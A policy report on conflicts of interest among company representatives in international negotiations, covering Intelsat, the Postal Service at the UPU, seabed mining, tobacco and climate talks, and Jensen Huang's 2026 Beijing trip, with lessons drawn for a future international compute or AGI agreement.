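Officials can check a company's figures with a rival more easily in radio than in compute. Koh described a contest over frequencies between 4 and 8 gigahertz, where mobile networks want more spectrum and satellite operators and government systems need protection. An official who doubts a mobile company's figures can ask a satellite company to check them. Chipmaking has so few suppliers that the only rival able to check a figure may be in another country or may want the same answer.

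Koh also gave a good example of disclosure. In a footnote, she said she was testifying in a personal capacity and named her current employer, the network equipment maker Ciena. She said Ciena takes no part in the conference and has no significant stake in the outcome. Senators could weigh her advice with that in mind, and anyone who knew of a stake she had missed could point it out.

### Foreign firms and political donors

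A company can have interests in several of the countries in a negotiation. In February 1995, the American delegation to a meeting of CITEL, the inter-American telecommunications body, included a manager from Northern Telecom, the US arm of a Canadian company. Canada is also a member of CITEL. One of the four company people at the tariff meeting came from the American arm of Cable and Wireless, a British firm.

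A US delegation may have good reasons to include staff of a foreign-owned company, which can employ thousands of Americans and know the technology well. This becomes dangerous when the company also has staff on another delegation. Suppose one country would accept four chip inspections a year but settle for two, and the other would accept anything between one and three. A company advising both would know both ranges before either lead negotiator did, and could nudge both countries towards two.

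The advisory committee's norm of one member per company wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to other countries' delegations. It can also be hard to say what counts as one company. Two of the 11 private advisers in January 1995 came from Bellcore, a research firm that the regional telephone companies owned jointly. Two of its owners, Bell Atlantic and NYNEX, had also sent their own people.

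Governments can also exclude company people for bad reasons. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported that officials of Qualcomm, Nokia and the digital radio firm Ibiquity, along with a consultant, had lost their places on a US delegation to CITEL, apparently because of political donations. Industry sources told the publication they couldn't remember anyone losing a place over a donation before. None of the three agencies that prepare American positions publicly defended the decision. A State Department spokeswoman had no comment, and NTIA's spokesman said his agency didn't pick the delegates.

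A donation to a political party is not a conflict of interest in talks on radio frequencies. Delegates have to support the American position whatever they think of the president. Removing some of them for their politics deprives the country of their knowledge and gives the remaining delegates a reason to tell the government what it wants to hear. If the State Department had published its criteria beforehand, someone would have had to explain which one the four removed delegates failed to meet.

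### Jensen Huang's trip to Beijing

Huang was not on the original passenger list for Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Trump then telephoned him, according to NDTV Profit, and on 12 May Huang flew to Alaska to board the president's plane at a refuelling stop.

Huang had a financial interest in chip policy. Customers based in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to late July 2026, about 8 per cent of its revenue, according to Observer. Huang owned about 3.5 per cent of the company, a stake worth roughly $140 billion at Nvidia's mid-November value of $4 trillion. An American official working on a deal to which Nvidia was a party could keep only $15,000 of its stock without a waiver.

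Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had argued for years that Chinese companies would keep building on American technology if they could buy it. In July 2025, days after he met Trump at the White House, the administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that Huang met Trump again in December and then spoke to Republican senators the same day. That month Trump allowed sales of more powerful chips to China, but Nvidia's best chips were still banned.

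Nvidia also bargained with the US government over these sales. Anews' *Nvidia CEO faces 11 hours of closed-door questioning by lawmakers* (2026) reports an account of Huang's later testimony by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Meeks, Trump first wanted 50 per cent of the revenue from H200 chips sold to China, and Nvidia got him down to 25 per cent. On $10 billion of sales, the difference would be $2.5 billion. So Trump took to Beijing a man who had negotiated against him on one of the main subjects that Chinese officials cared about.

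There were reasons to take Huang. He knew what Chinese customers were buying and which American chips they would refuse, and presidents often bring executives on foreign visits. His argument for selling chips was also a policy view that Sacks and other officials shared. Nothing published shows that he negotiated for the United States or saw its negotiating instructions, but the long flight with the president gave him a better chance to influence policy than most accredited advisers get.

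### The intelligence warnings and what followed

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials believed a Chinese executive at Megaspeed was passing information to Beijing. Huang had been in a relationship with her. Rogers (2026), in *Nvidia fallout casts a long shadow over Trump-Xi meeting in China*, reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, briefed Trump on the intelligence in May while they were aboard the plane. It was at least Trump's second briefing on the matter. According to NDTV Profit, Rubio briefed him before Huang boarded. Trump said he didn't recall a briefing and that, if officials had mentioned it, it "didn't make much of an impact on me".

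Beijing denied that the woman was a spy and called the American conclusions "smears and slanders". The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said investigators had reached no conclusion about her alleged role. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or its trade secrets. The people who described the intelligence to reporters may have had a motive for doing so, since a former official told The Washington Post that some of Trump's security team wanted to destroy Huang's influence over him.

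Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, after further reports about his private life. It voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). Trump wrote that the government had no reason to think Huang's return posed a national security risk and no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump had lobbied for the return, WXXI News reports, though Huang denied that the president pressured the board. The company also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, President 'effective immediately'* (2026).

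On 1 December the leaders of two House committees questioned Huang in private, under oath, for nearly 12 hours. In prepared remarks he said he hadn't believed the woman was a spy and the government had never given him a defensive briefing. In such briefings, officials warn a person that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to national security. Nvidia called his appearance part of its commitment to transparency.

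Huang's testimony also bears on how executives gain access to a leader. He said he had regularly deleted messages, including those with Trump, and promised to keep them in future. He also said the White House had asked Nvidia to donate to Trump's new ballroom and that he considered it an honour to contribute. According to Meeks, Nvidia gave $25 million and the approval of H200 sales followed within a few months. The timing doesn't show that the donation led to the approval, and the deleted messages will make it harder to find out whether it did.

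### Which vetting rule applied?

Probably no rule required anyone to check Huang's interests or foreign contacts before the trip. Reporting and testimony so far have not identified one, though several rules nearly applied.

The Energy Department gave Huang a security clearance in 2019 so that he could visit a nuclear weapons laboratory that uses Nvidia's chips, according to a CNN report relayed in Republic World's *Jensen Huang’s ‘US Nuke Secrets’ Access Exposed?* (2026). Huang acknowledged that the clearance was active during the relationship and that he never reported the relationship, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Chief Offers New Details Of Affair In Closed Hearing*. His lawyers advised him that he didn't have to, but David Laufman, a former head of the Justice Department's counterintelligence section, disagreed in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s new revelations on affairs expose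 security blindspot* (2026). Whoever is right, a clearance only governs access to secrets, so it doesn't settle whether a chip seller should accompany the president to talks with a major customer's government.

In March 2026 Trump had also put Huang on his council of science advisers. If that made Huang a special government employee, section 208 would apply to his work for the council, but flying to Beijing as the president's guest may not count as council work. The 1979 guidelines cover accredited delegations, and nothing suggests that Huang was an accredited delegate. The head of the world's most valuable chip designer could therefore go to a summit without appearing on the kind of public list required for a Bellcore engineer who went to Geneva for a week.

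More screening might not have changed much, because by these accounts the president already had the intelligence. The larger gap was that no other official seems to have had the job of deciding whether Huang could come. A president could overrule such an official, but if he had been required to do so in writing, as with a waiver, Congress could have examined his reasons.

### Conditions for admitting company people

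Each person from a company should have a written role before the talks, for example to answer questions on chip tracking but not to speak in sessions. The lead negotiator can then ask her to leave when the discussion turns to export quotas, without an argument about her status. If she is to speak for the country on a subject, the document should name that subject and explain why no official can do so instead.

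A chip engineer on a national delegation should disclose her employer's position as well as her own finances. She may own few shares outright but be due to receive $200,000 of stock over the next three years if she stays at the company. She can't sell stock she hasn't received, so the usual remedy of divestment doesn't work. The government can still use her, as long as it treats her estimates as coming from an interested party and pays someone else to check them.

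A security check on someone from a company should cover foreign payments and close relationships, and end with a defensive briefing on what to look out for. Anyone who joins at the last minute, however senior, should stay out of meetings about the talks until the check is complete. Until then, they should also not discuss the talks privately with the head of government, though this is harder to enforce. At the least, an official should keep a note of any conversation about the agreement, and the person from the company should agree not to delete messages.

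No one from a company should learn the state's red lines, meaning the worst terms it would accept. Suppose the cabinet will accept an error of at most 1 per cent in a chip count. If the lead negotiator asks a company engineer only what it would cost to achieve 1 per cent, she can guess the limit. He should ask for the cost at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 per cent, and she should leave before the delegation discusses her answers. If a company knew its government would settle for 2 per cent, it would have little reason to mention a cheap way of reaching 1 per cent.

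A firm should sit on only one country's delegation, and the rule should count subsidiaries, jointly owned companies and paid consultants as part of the firm. This rule is difficult to apply because so few firms understand the technology. If Nvidia joined the American delegation, a smaller country might have nobody who could explain the company's chips. The negotiators could hold a joint technical session where Nvidia answers every delegation's questions in the same room. That would make it harder for the company to give governments different estimates.

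The government should publish the list of company people, with their employers and roles, before the first session and update it whenever someone joins or leaves. It should also check the list as a whole for balance. For a 1992 meeting on Antarctic marine life, the State Department took two private advisers, one from a company in Kodiak, Alaska, and one from the Sierra Club, an environmental group. If every outside adviser on a compute delegation works for a company that sells chips or rents them out, the head of the delegation should add an academic or someone from a company that buys them. When talks have to stay secret, the government can give the list to a legislative committee in confidence, as long as the committee still has time to object.

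## When the national representative is itself a company or an operator

Some states have given their national seat to a company, or to the public agency that runs the service under negotiation, instead of putting a company engineer on a delegation with officials who can overrule her. The usual remedies for a conflict of interest don't work in this arrangement. A satellite company can't divest as an official would by selling her shares, because it needs its satellite business to do the job the state chose it for. If it recuses itself, the state has no one at the negotiation. States have still chosen such representatives for satellites, mail and seabed mining, often for good reasons, and a state with one large AI company could find the same reasons persuasive.

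### COMSAT's three jobs at Intelsat

The fullest example is the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which Congress created in 1962 as a private, profit-seeking company to work with other countries on building a worldwide satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how US departments disagreed about who should own the system. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department wanted it because it worried about monopoly. The Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared that the legislation for a public one would take too long. Congress chose a private company with some state influence. Telecommunications carriers received half the shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed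 three of the 15 directors.

Without COMSAT, the satellite system would probably have belonged to AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States and traditionally negotiated with foreign governments itself. AT&T's satellites would have served mainly the rich countries, where most of the calls went. So Congress created COMSAT, itself a company, partly to stop AT&T from conducting American foreign policy.

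In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat, an international organisation that would own the satellites. COMSAT held the American seat, managed the system for every member, and sold satellite capacity in the United States. According to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), all the parties had designated COMSAT as manager.

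Votes depended on expected use, and Americans made more international calls than anyone else, so the United States started with 60.1 per cent. Its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent, however many countries joined. The most important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so if all three sided with the Americans, the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

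COMSAT had a conflict of interest because it was both manager and member. If another member complained that it was spending too much on a satellite, COMSAT had the largest vote on the complaint. It could also propose a bigger satellite as manager, vote for it as a member and then sell the extra capacity at home. Forethought notes that the members made most decisions unanimously. This could mean that COMSAT used its power carefully, or that the others saw little point in voting against it.

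### What the other members changed

The Europeans accepted the 1964 terms largely because everyone promised to renegotiate them later. The terms they secured in 1971 suggest what they had disliked about the earlier ones.

There were again two agreements. Governments signed the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which made them Parties. Each government then signed a second text, the Operating Agreement, or designated a telecommunications company or agency to sign it. Whoever signed the second text became a Signatory, which this report calls a signatory entity. The signatory entities put up the money, received a return on it and ran the system through two of Intelsat's three main bodies:

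| Body | Who sat in it | Votes | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | General policy, amendments to the main agreement, complaints from governments |
| Meeting of Signatories | Signatory entities | One each | General rules on access, sharing out capacity and setting charges |
| Board of Governors | About 20 governors for the larger investors, plus a few for regional groups | Weighted by use of the satellites | Satellites, contracts, finances and prices |

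The governments had limited control over the board. Their assembly normally met every two years, while the board met at least four times a year. The board had to give the assembly's views "due and proper consideration" but did not have to follow them, and no body could interfere with another's powers. A government that disliked the board's prices had to work mainly through its own signatory entity. The agreement left the relationship between the two to each country's domestic law, which therefore determined whether a government could give its signatory entity orders.

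COMSAT gradually lost the job of manager. It received a six-year contract, but Intelsat's own director general was to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of the contract. Until then, a secretary general kept the board informed. He could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but could not take part, and he had no power to supervise it. This was weak oversight of a manager that also voted on the board, though its contract did have an end date.

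The agreement also limited any governor to 40 per cent of the board's votes and divided the excess equally among the others. For example, if COMSAT's use of the satellites entitled it to 52 per cent and there were 19 other governors, each of them would gain about 0.6 percentage points. With 40 per cent, COMSAT could still block the two-thirds majority that decisions normally required. But a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so on a board of 20, 17 governors could outvote COMSAT and two allies.

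The limit mattered less as other countries used the satellites more. By 1996 COMSAT's investment share was 19 per cent, still the largest.

### When the government changed its policy

COMSAT's interests were close to the US government's as long as the government's main aim was for Intelsat to succeed. They diverged in 1984, when President Reagan allowed other American companies to run international satellites. COMSAT then represented a government that wanted Intelsat to face competition, while being Intelsat's largest investor.

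The government kept control by instructing COMSAT how to vote. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a study by the congressional auditors at GAO, reports that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided on these instructions together, after COMSAT had given its views. Consulting COMSAT was sensible because it knew the system best, but it meant that the agencies based their instructions partly on advice from the company they were instructing.

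COMSAT was also the only American company that could buy capacity directly from Intelsat for resale in the United States. Companies that launched their own satellites had to consult Intelsat before starting a service, to show that they would not cause it radio interference or "significant economic harm". Under the 1971 agreement, this consultation went through the Board of Governors, where COMSAT and its foreign partners sat. Companies that had been through the process complained that the information they handed over was sensitive and proprietary, but COMSAT told GAO that none of it could help a competitor.

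A separate agency, the FCC, regulated COMSAT, but many foreign signatory entities had a worse conflict of interest because they also regulated telecommunications in their own countries. Satellite companies told GAO that some licensing authorities approved only ground stations that used Intelsat's satellites, and that others charged prohibitive tariffs or refused to connect rivals to the telephone network.

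The cost of this to customers is hard to estimate because GAO could not get usable figures on prices and costs. Intelsat's main competitors for international telephone calls were fibre-optic cables, which reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996. According to COMSAT, many signatory entities also believed they carried burdens their rivals did not, because Intelsat had to serve the whole world without price discrimination. Intelsat had also achieved what its founders wanted, with satellites reaching every inhabited region by 1969, five years after the first agreement.

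Congress tightened the rules towards the end. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's report on its bill, *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999), proposed that COMSAT argue for turning Intelsat into an ordinary private company, consult the government before voting on this and obey its instructions. If another company bought COMSAT, the president and the FCC would have to make sure that the instructions guarded against conflicts of interest. This was a practical concern because the aerospace company Lockheed Martin was seeking control of COMSAT, which the FCC approved in July 2000.

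The bill also gave COMSAT a financial reason to cooperate. If Intelsat did not become private on acceptable terms by 2002, the United States would withdraw, and COMSAT would get back only the book value of its investment, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to be less than the market value. For example, if the books showed $100 million for a stake that would sell for $150 million, COMSAT would lose $50 million. A government can sometimes arrange for a company that represents it to lose money when the government does not get what it wants, though it can't make the company disinterested.

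The committee did not want to require written instructions, because negotiators sometimes have to change position too quickly to wait for them. But under 47 USC 765a, which took effect in March 2000, COMSAT lost the legal immunity it had enjoyed as a signatory, except when it carried out a specific written instruction from the government. COMSAT therefore had a good reason to ask for any telephone instruction in writing. Written instructions also left a record of who had decided what, which would help a legislature later.

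The arrangement ended on 18 July 2001, when Intelsat became a private company, according to a filing held by the FCC (2002).

### Would an Intelsat for AI have the same problem?

MacAskill and Hadshar propose early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant intellectual work. They argue that Intelsat shows how states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that they can agree on terms within two years. They also say that governments were more involved in satellites than they have been in AI, that the military uses of AGI would matter more than those of satellites, and that the United States depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites.

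When COMSAT lost the management job, a company that sold the product no longer held that role. The loss was also a decline in American influence, which is mainly how their study treats it.

A follow-up, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), comes closer to dealing with the conflict. The author calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Companies could buy equity and share in the profits, but only countries could sit on the board or vote. This would remove the most obvious problem with COMSAT, because no company would hold a country's seat.

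The project would still hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. The chosen company would know much more about the work than the board supervising it, as COMSAT did. It would also have its own products, which the project's research could improve. The proposal requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include choosing the company, deploying a model and handing intellectual property to a private firm.

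But the proposal's treatment of company equity could weaken that protection. The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. If companies bought all of it and their non-voting shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. That is just over the two-thirds it would need to choose the company alone. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty attached to it includes only the two-thirds of votes. The treaty should include both conditions.

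Even if companies were barred from the board, the draft would let a government send an official who used to work for one of the competing AI companies, or an executive on leave from one. That person would then help choose the contractor, so the ordinary screening rules would still be necessary.

The draft also repeats a feature of Intelsat that satellite companies complained about. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only if the project approved, and they would have to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A company seeking approval might have to describe its plans to an organisation that was building a competing model, perhaps with help from the company's closest rival. The project could reduce this problem by having a separate office handle approvals and barring it from sharing applications with the contractor. This would cost little and be much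 easier to arrange at the start than once the contractor was used to seeing the files.

### The US Postal Service and its competitors

Choosing a public body instead of a private company does not by itself avoid these problems. For years, the US Postal Service represented the United States at the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the United Nations agency that sets common rules for international mail. Congress had authorized it by statute to negotiate and conclude postal treaties with the president's consent. It also competed with private carriers for parcels and express deliveries.

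The carriers, which included United Parcel Service and FedEx, complained through their trade association. According to GAO's *Postal and Telecommunications Sector Representation in International Organizations* (1998), they said the Postal Service gained an unfair advantage from negotiating the agreements and from its exclusive access to foreign postal services through the UPU. They wanted someone else to lead the American delegation, and they wanted a more public process and a place on the delegation for themselves. They had asked the president for a place at the UPU's 1994 congress but did not get one.

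The Postal Service replied that it was only doing what the law provided. It added that UPU rules bind national postal services but not private carriers, so it would be wrong for the carriers to take part. The UPU existed to help postal services meet their duty to deliver everywhere, a duty the carriers did not have.

The second argument is stronger than it may sound, because a rule can affect a company without binding it. For example, suppose the Postal Service agrees that foreign postal services will deliver American catalogues for $2 each. A private carrier that has to pay $4 for the same delivery will lose customers, although no rule applies to it. The right price may well be $2, but the Postal Service gains from the price it negotiates. Still, a company that wants a say in the rules but has no duty under them can easily ask for rules that are expensive for someone else.

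GAO compared this with the American approach to the ITU, where the State Department led and its advisory committee had to announce meetings and keep detailed minutes. For postal matters, the Postal Service held occasional invitation-only briefings and kept no official minutes. The American delegation to the UPU's congress consisted mostly of Postal Service staff, with a few State Department officials.

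The Postal Service objected that the ITU was the wrong model because telecommunications was governed differently from the postal sector and relied on private companies, rather than a public body, to meet the duty to serve everyone. GAO did not say whether the model fitted, but noted that telecommunications had an independent regulator and the postal sector did not. The lack of an independent postal regulator strengthens the carriers' case, because no expert agency could tell the State Department when the Postal Service was confusing its own interest with the country's.

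In October 1998 GAO described a bill before Congress that would give the lead to the secretary of state and require both the secretary and the Postal Service to consult other agencies, customers and private carriers. Under this arrangement, the Postal Service would still explain what a rule would cost to carry out, but an official who doesn't run a mail service would decide whether the country should accept it. The secretary might depend so heavily on the Postal Service's figures that little would change in practice, so the duty to consult private carriers matters as much as the change of lead.

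### A mining executive in Nauru's seat

Small states have another reason to rely on a company, because it may have far more specialists than the government. Nauru, a Pacific island country, has sponsored a subsidiary of The Metals Company (formerly DeepGreen Metals) since 2011 at the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining beneath international waters. Nauru has few natural resources on land, and the sponsorship gave it a chance to benefit from metals it could not have mined alone.

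On 27 February 2019, DeepGreen's chief executive, Barron, spoke to the ISA's Council from Nauru's seat. He stated his job at the company, and the published text, *Address to ISA Council* (Barron, 2019), calls him a member of the Nauru delegation. He argued that metals from the seabed would cause far less climate damage than metals from mines on land, and admitted that mining would disturb life on the ocean floor. He urged the Council to finish its mining rules by July 2020, as planned. Barron's company would be subject to those rules, and the draft that the Council discussed that week included a financial model and an inspection system, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 February* (2019).

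Everyone in the room could know who employed him, and many delegations don't disclose that much. But it was hard to tell whose position he was giving, so a delegate who disagreed with him could not be sure she was disagreeing with Nauru. He called Nauru and Kiribati "our sponsoring states", as a company would, and most of the speech was about what DeepGreen had found and believed.

The speech also contains a large error. Barron said that producing the metals for a billion electric cars from mines on land would emit more than 1,800 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, about 50 years of the world's emissions. By his own figures, producing the 56 million tonnes of nickel, at 23 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram, would emit about 1.3 gigatonnes. The cobalt and manganese would add less than 0.1 gigatonnes. He gave no rate for copper, but copper could not plausibly account for the rest. He seems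 to have meant 1,800 million tonnes, which is 1.8 gigatonnes, or about 18 days of the world's emissions at the rate he cited. The mistake doesn't affect his claim that seabed metals are cleaner than others, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate. But it made the Council's choice look far more urgent by overstating the emissions at stake about a thousandfold. An official with no stake in the company might have checked the figure before anyone presented it on Nauru's behalf.

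The campaign report *Why the Rush* said that Barron's appearance cast doubt on the ISA's integrity, and pointed to his close relationship with Baron Waqa, then Nauru's president. In 2021 Nauru used a little-known procedure that gave the ISA two years to write the rules. RNZ's *Nauru urged to reverse deep sea mining push* (2021) reported that opponents tried to stop the move. The deadline passed in July 2023 without an agreement, and members put off adopting the rules until 2025.

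Climate Home News (2023) reported that Barron was on Nauru's delegation again that month, with another executive from his company and two mining consultants. He was not unusual by then. Civillini (2023), in *Metals and mining industry representatives join government delegations at UN talks*, counted at least 33 executives and employees of companies involved in seabed mining on member states' delegations. Criticism had evidently not stopped the practice. The other members protected themselves mainly by voting to delay the rules.

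Nauru may have its own reasons to support mining, since a poor country may reasonably want it to begin. Under a later president, David Adeang, Nauru was still calling for mining rules at the UN General Assembly in September 2024, according to RNZ (2024). But a country that depends on one company for its expertise would also keep the same position from one president to the next, so this consistency doesn't show whether the company had taken over Nauru's foreign policy. Their interests differ on subjects such as how much a miner pays and who is responsible for damage, and on these Nauru needs advice from someone who doesn't work for the miner.

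### What the cases have in common

| Representative | Who chose it | What it gained | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMSAT at Intelsat | The US government, after Congress created the company | Votes, the early management job and the sole right to buy capacity for resale at home | The government came to want competition for a system in which COMSAT had invested | It lost the management job, faced a limit on votes, and finally lost its role when Intelsat became private |
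| Foreign telephone authorities at Intelsat | Their own governments | A share of Intelsat's earnings | Many could keep Intelsat's rivals out of their own markets | Some countries privatised them or opened their markets |
| US Postal Service at the UPU | Congress | The lead in negotiations and direct access to foreign postal services | Its competitors had no place on the delegation and little formal say | A bill in 1998 proposed giving the lead to the secretary of state |
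| DeepGreen's chief executive for Nauru at the ISA | Nauru's government | A chance to address the Council that was writing the company's rules | Delegates could not easily tell the company's position from the state's | Members delayed the rules, but he joined the delegation again in 2023 |

In each case the representative knew the subject better than the officials who might have replaced it, and the choice was reasonable when the state made it. The problems came from other advantages the representative had. COMSAT also had an exclusive right to resell, the telephone authorities could license their competitors, and the Postal Service led the talks with no regulator to question its figures. A government can often remove such advantages and keep the same representative.

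### If a state names its AI company

Suppose one data-centre operator runs 80 per cent of a middle-sized country's advanced chips and trains the country's best-known AI model. The country is about to join an agreement on compute, and the operator offers to represent it.

There is a serious case for letting an operator represent the state. The operator has hundreds of engineers, while the technology ministry may have three. The operator also knows within a day whether it can meet a reporting deadline, so the other states can rely on what it promises. If the agreement sets up a shared data centre, the operator can pay the country's share of the cost, as COMSAT did after raising $200 million from investors in 1964. In the early years, the government and the company may both mainly want to get the project running.

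The argument against letting an operator represent its country is that the two will not always want the same thing. Suppose the shared data centre sells computing time to the operator at $2 per chip-hour, and the operator resells it at home for $3. Domestic customers use 20 million chip-hours a year, so the operator earns $20 million before its own costs. Another member then proposes letting universities and start-ups buy directly at $2, which would shift that $20 million from the operator to its customers. The lower price would also attract new users, who would buy another 5 million chip-hours. Those hours would be worth $2.50 each to them on average, so the country would gain $2.5 million overall. A government could well vote for the proposal, but an operator voting on the country's behalf would lose $20 million if it passed.

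The operator's conflict would be worse in talks on caps or inspections, because it would be negotiating the limits on its own models and buildings. It might also see the plans of domestic competitors who needed the country's approval for a training run.

The government would also find it hard to replace the operator. Under the 1971 satellite agreement, a state could replace its signatory entity, but the new one had to take over all the old one's outstanding obligations. If the operator had promised $2 billion towards a shared data centre, few other companies in the country could take on that commitment. The operator would know this, so it would have little reason to take a threat of replacement seriously.

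A company that represents a state could also come under foreign ownership. The Emirati company G42, for example, plans to become mostly American-owned. If the Emirates had made G42 their representative in an international body, Americans would soon own most of the company holding the Emirati seat. The law that ended COMSAT's immunity also allowed the FCC to restrict foreign ownership of an American signatory entity on national security grounds. A state could go further and make the designation lapse automatically when control of the company changes.

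The state can divide the work by subject. An official should represent it on caps, inspections, membership and anything else that decides what companies may do. The operator can sit on a technical or operating body that settles matters such as maintenance, data formats and cooling equipment. Prices are harder to assign because they seem like an operating matter but also decide how much the operator earns, so the government should at least tell the operator how to vote on them.

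The company also needs terms of appointment, which domestic law must set if the agreement doesn't, as Intelsat's didn't. The government should give its voting instructions in writing and protect the company from lawsuits only when it follows them. It should not grant the company an exclusive right to resell what the international body provides. The agency that regulates data centres should be independent of the company and have enough engineers to check its advice. Competitors and customers should be able to comment on the country's position at meetings whose minutes are published, except for anything that would reveal its fallback positions. The appointment should end after a few years unless the government renews it, because the company's interests and the country's may have diverged by then.

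These terms require officials who understand the subject well enough to instruct the company. A government with three specialists may feel it can't spare any, but instructing a company takes fewer people than replacing it. One engineer who reads the operator's proposals full time and can ask a foreign expert for a second opinion would notice most of the votes where the operator's interests differ from the country's. If her salary is $300,000 a year, the example above would repay it eight times over.

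A very small state may have nobody to send as its negotiator except a company executive. It could still have one of its diplomats sit beside the executive, read out the national position and cast the vote. The executive would then answer technical questions in the company's name, and the other delegations would know whether they were hearing from the state or the company.

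## Rules in the agreement itself, and representation after signature

A government can screen only its own representatives. The United States can read its negotiator's disclosure form, but it gets no such form from China, and China has to trust the American screening.

This matters more because a negotiator's conflict of interest can hurt the other state instead of her own. In the earlier example of two states sharing 100,000 chips, state A's delegate was reluctant to sign because of stock she owned, and state B got 10,000 fewer chips as a result. A's government had no reason to make her sell the stock, and B couldn't void the treaty under Article 50, because nobody had corrupted B's own representative. If B wants protection from conflicts of interest among A's delegates, it has to get rules written into the agreement.

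### What the tobacco treaty asks of delegations

Governments have gone furthest in restricting who can represent them in tobacco control. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC) requires parties to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under Recommendation 4.9 of the article's guidelines, which the parties adopted in 2008, a party should not nominate to its delegation anyone who works for the tobacco industry or for an entity that furthers the industry's interests. Parties should also keep representatives of state-owned tobacco companies off their delegations.

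The guidelines use the word "should", which makes this a recommendation. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) argues that parties must take the guidelines into account because they have to carry out the treaty in good faith. This is a campaign group's interpretation, and even if it is right, a party could consider the recommendation and still send a cigarette company executive to represent it.

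Some parties apparently did send industry people. In Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics*, a Corporate Accountability campaigner said parties wanted declarations of interest because they had seen what industry representatives did to delegations. The parties later agreed that each would formally state, when naming its delegates, that it had observed Article 5.3 and been "mindful" of the recommendations. But each party chooses the format, according to Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021). A government can therefore send a one-line letter that doesn't name its delegates' employers, and the other parties will learn little from it.

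The recommendation also has gaps. It doesn't cover someone who left a tobacco company last month, because that person no longer works for it. The industry can also influence a delegation without placing anyone on it, by persuading officials who have no conflict of interest to declare. SEATCA's *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations*, from a Southeast Asian campaign group, describes companies pressing finance and trade ministries with misleading claims about jobs and tax revenue.

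States have never had complete freedom in choosing representatives, although the usual objection to such rules is that a sovereign state may send whomever it likes. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a host government can declare a diplomat unwelcome without giving a reason. The sending state then has to recall the diplomat or end their duties, but it still chooses the replacement. The WHO FCTC parties partly conceded the objection when they adopted the tobacco guidelines without prejudice to their "sovereign right" to set their own tobacco policies.

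A total ban on industry staff would also hamper talks on compute more than talks on tobacco, because negotiators need a chip designer's help far more than health officials need a cigarette maker's.

### Counting lobbyists at the climate summits

The UN climate summits, known as COPs, rely on disclosure instead of exclusion. Since COP28 in 2023, participants have had to state their affiliation, the news agency AP reported. They may also state their relationship with the government or organisation that nominated them, and the public list of participants marks those who decline. According to the Irish news site The Journal, the list now also includes people on "party overflow" badges, which governments give to attendees outside their core delegations.

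At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, 19 per cent of people on national delegations still chose not to disclose their relationship with whoever nominated them, according to a Transparency International analysis reported in *COP31* (Gulati, 2026). Including those who described themselves only as a "guest" of the nominating body, which gives the public almost no information, raises the figure to 42 per cent.

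Starting with COP30, the climate secretariat also let observers disclose who paid for their trip, according to UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*. This disclosure is optional as well. Transparency International welcomed the change but pointed out that it focused on observers, while state delegates often conceal their affiliations.

The published lists let outsiders count the people with ties to fossil fuels. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, does this each year using the provisional list. According to Global Witness, one of the groups involved, the campaigners used only public sources at COP27, such as company websites and news reports, and left out banks, farming and petrochemicals. The results since then come from Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks* and *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse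 delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations*, The Wire, and Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026).

| Summit | Result | What the campaigners counted |
|---|---|---|
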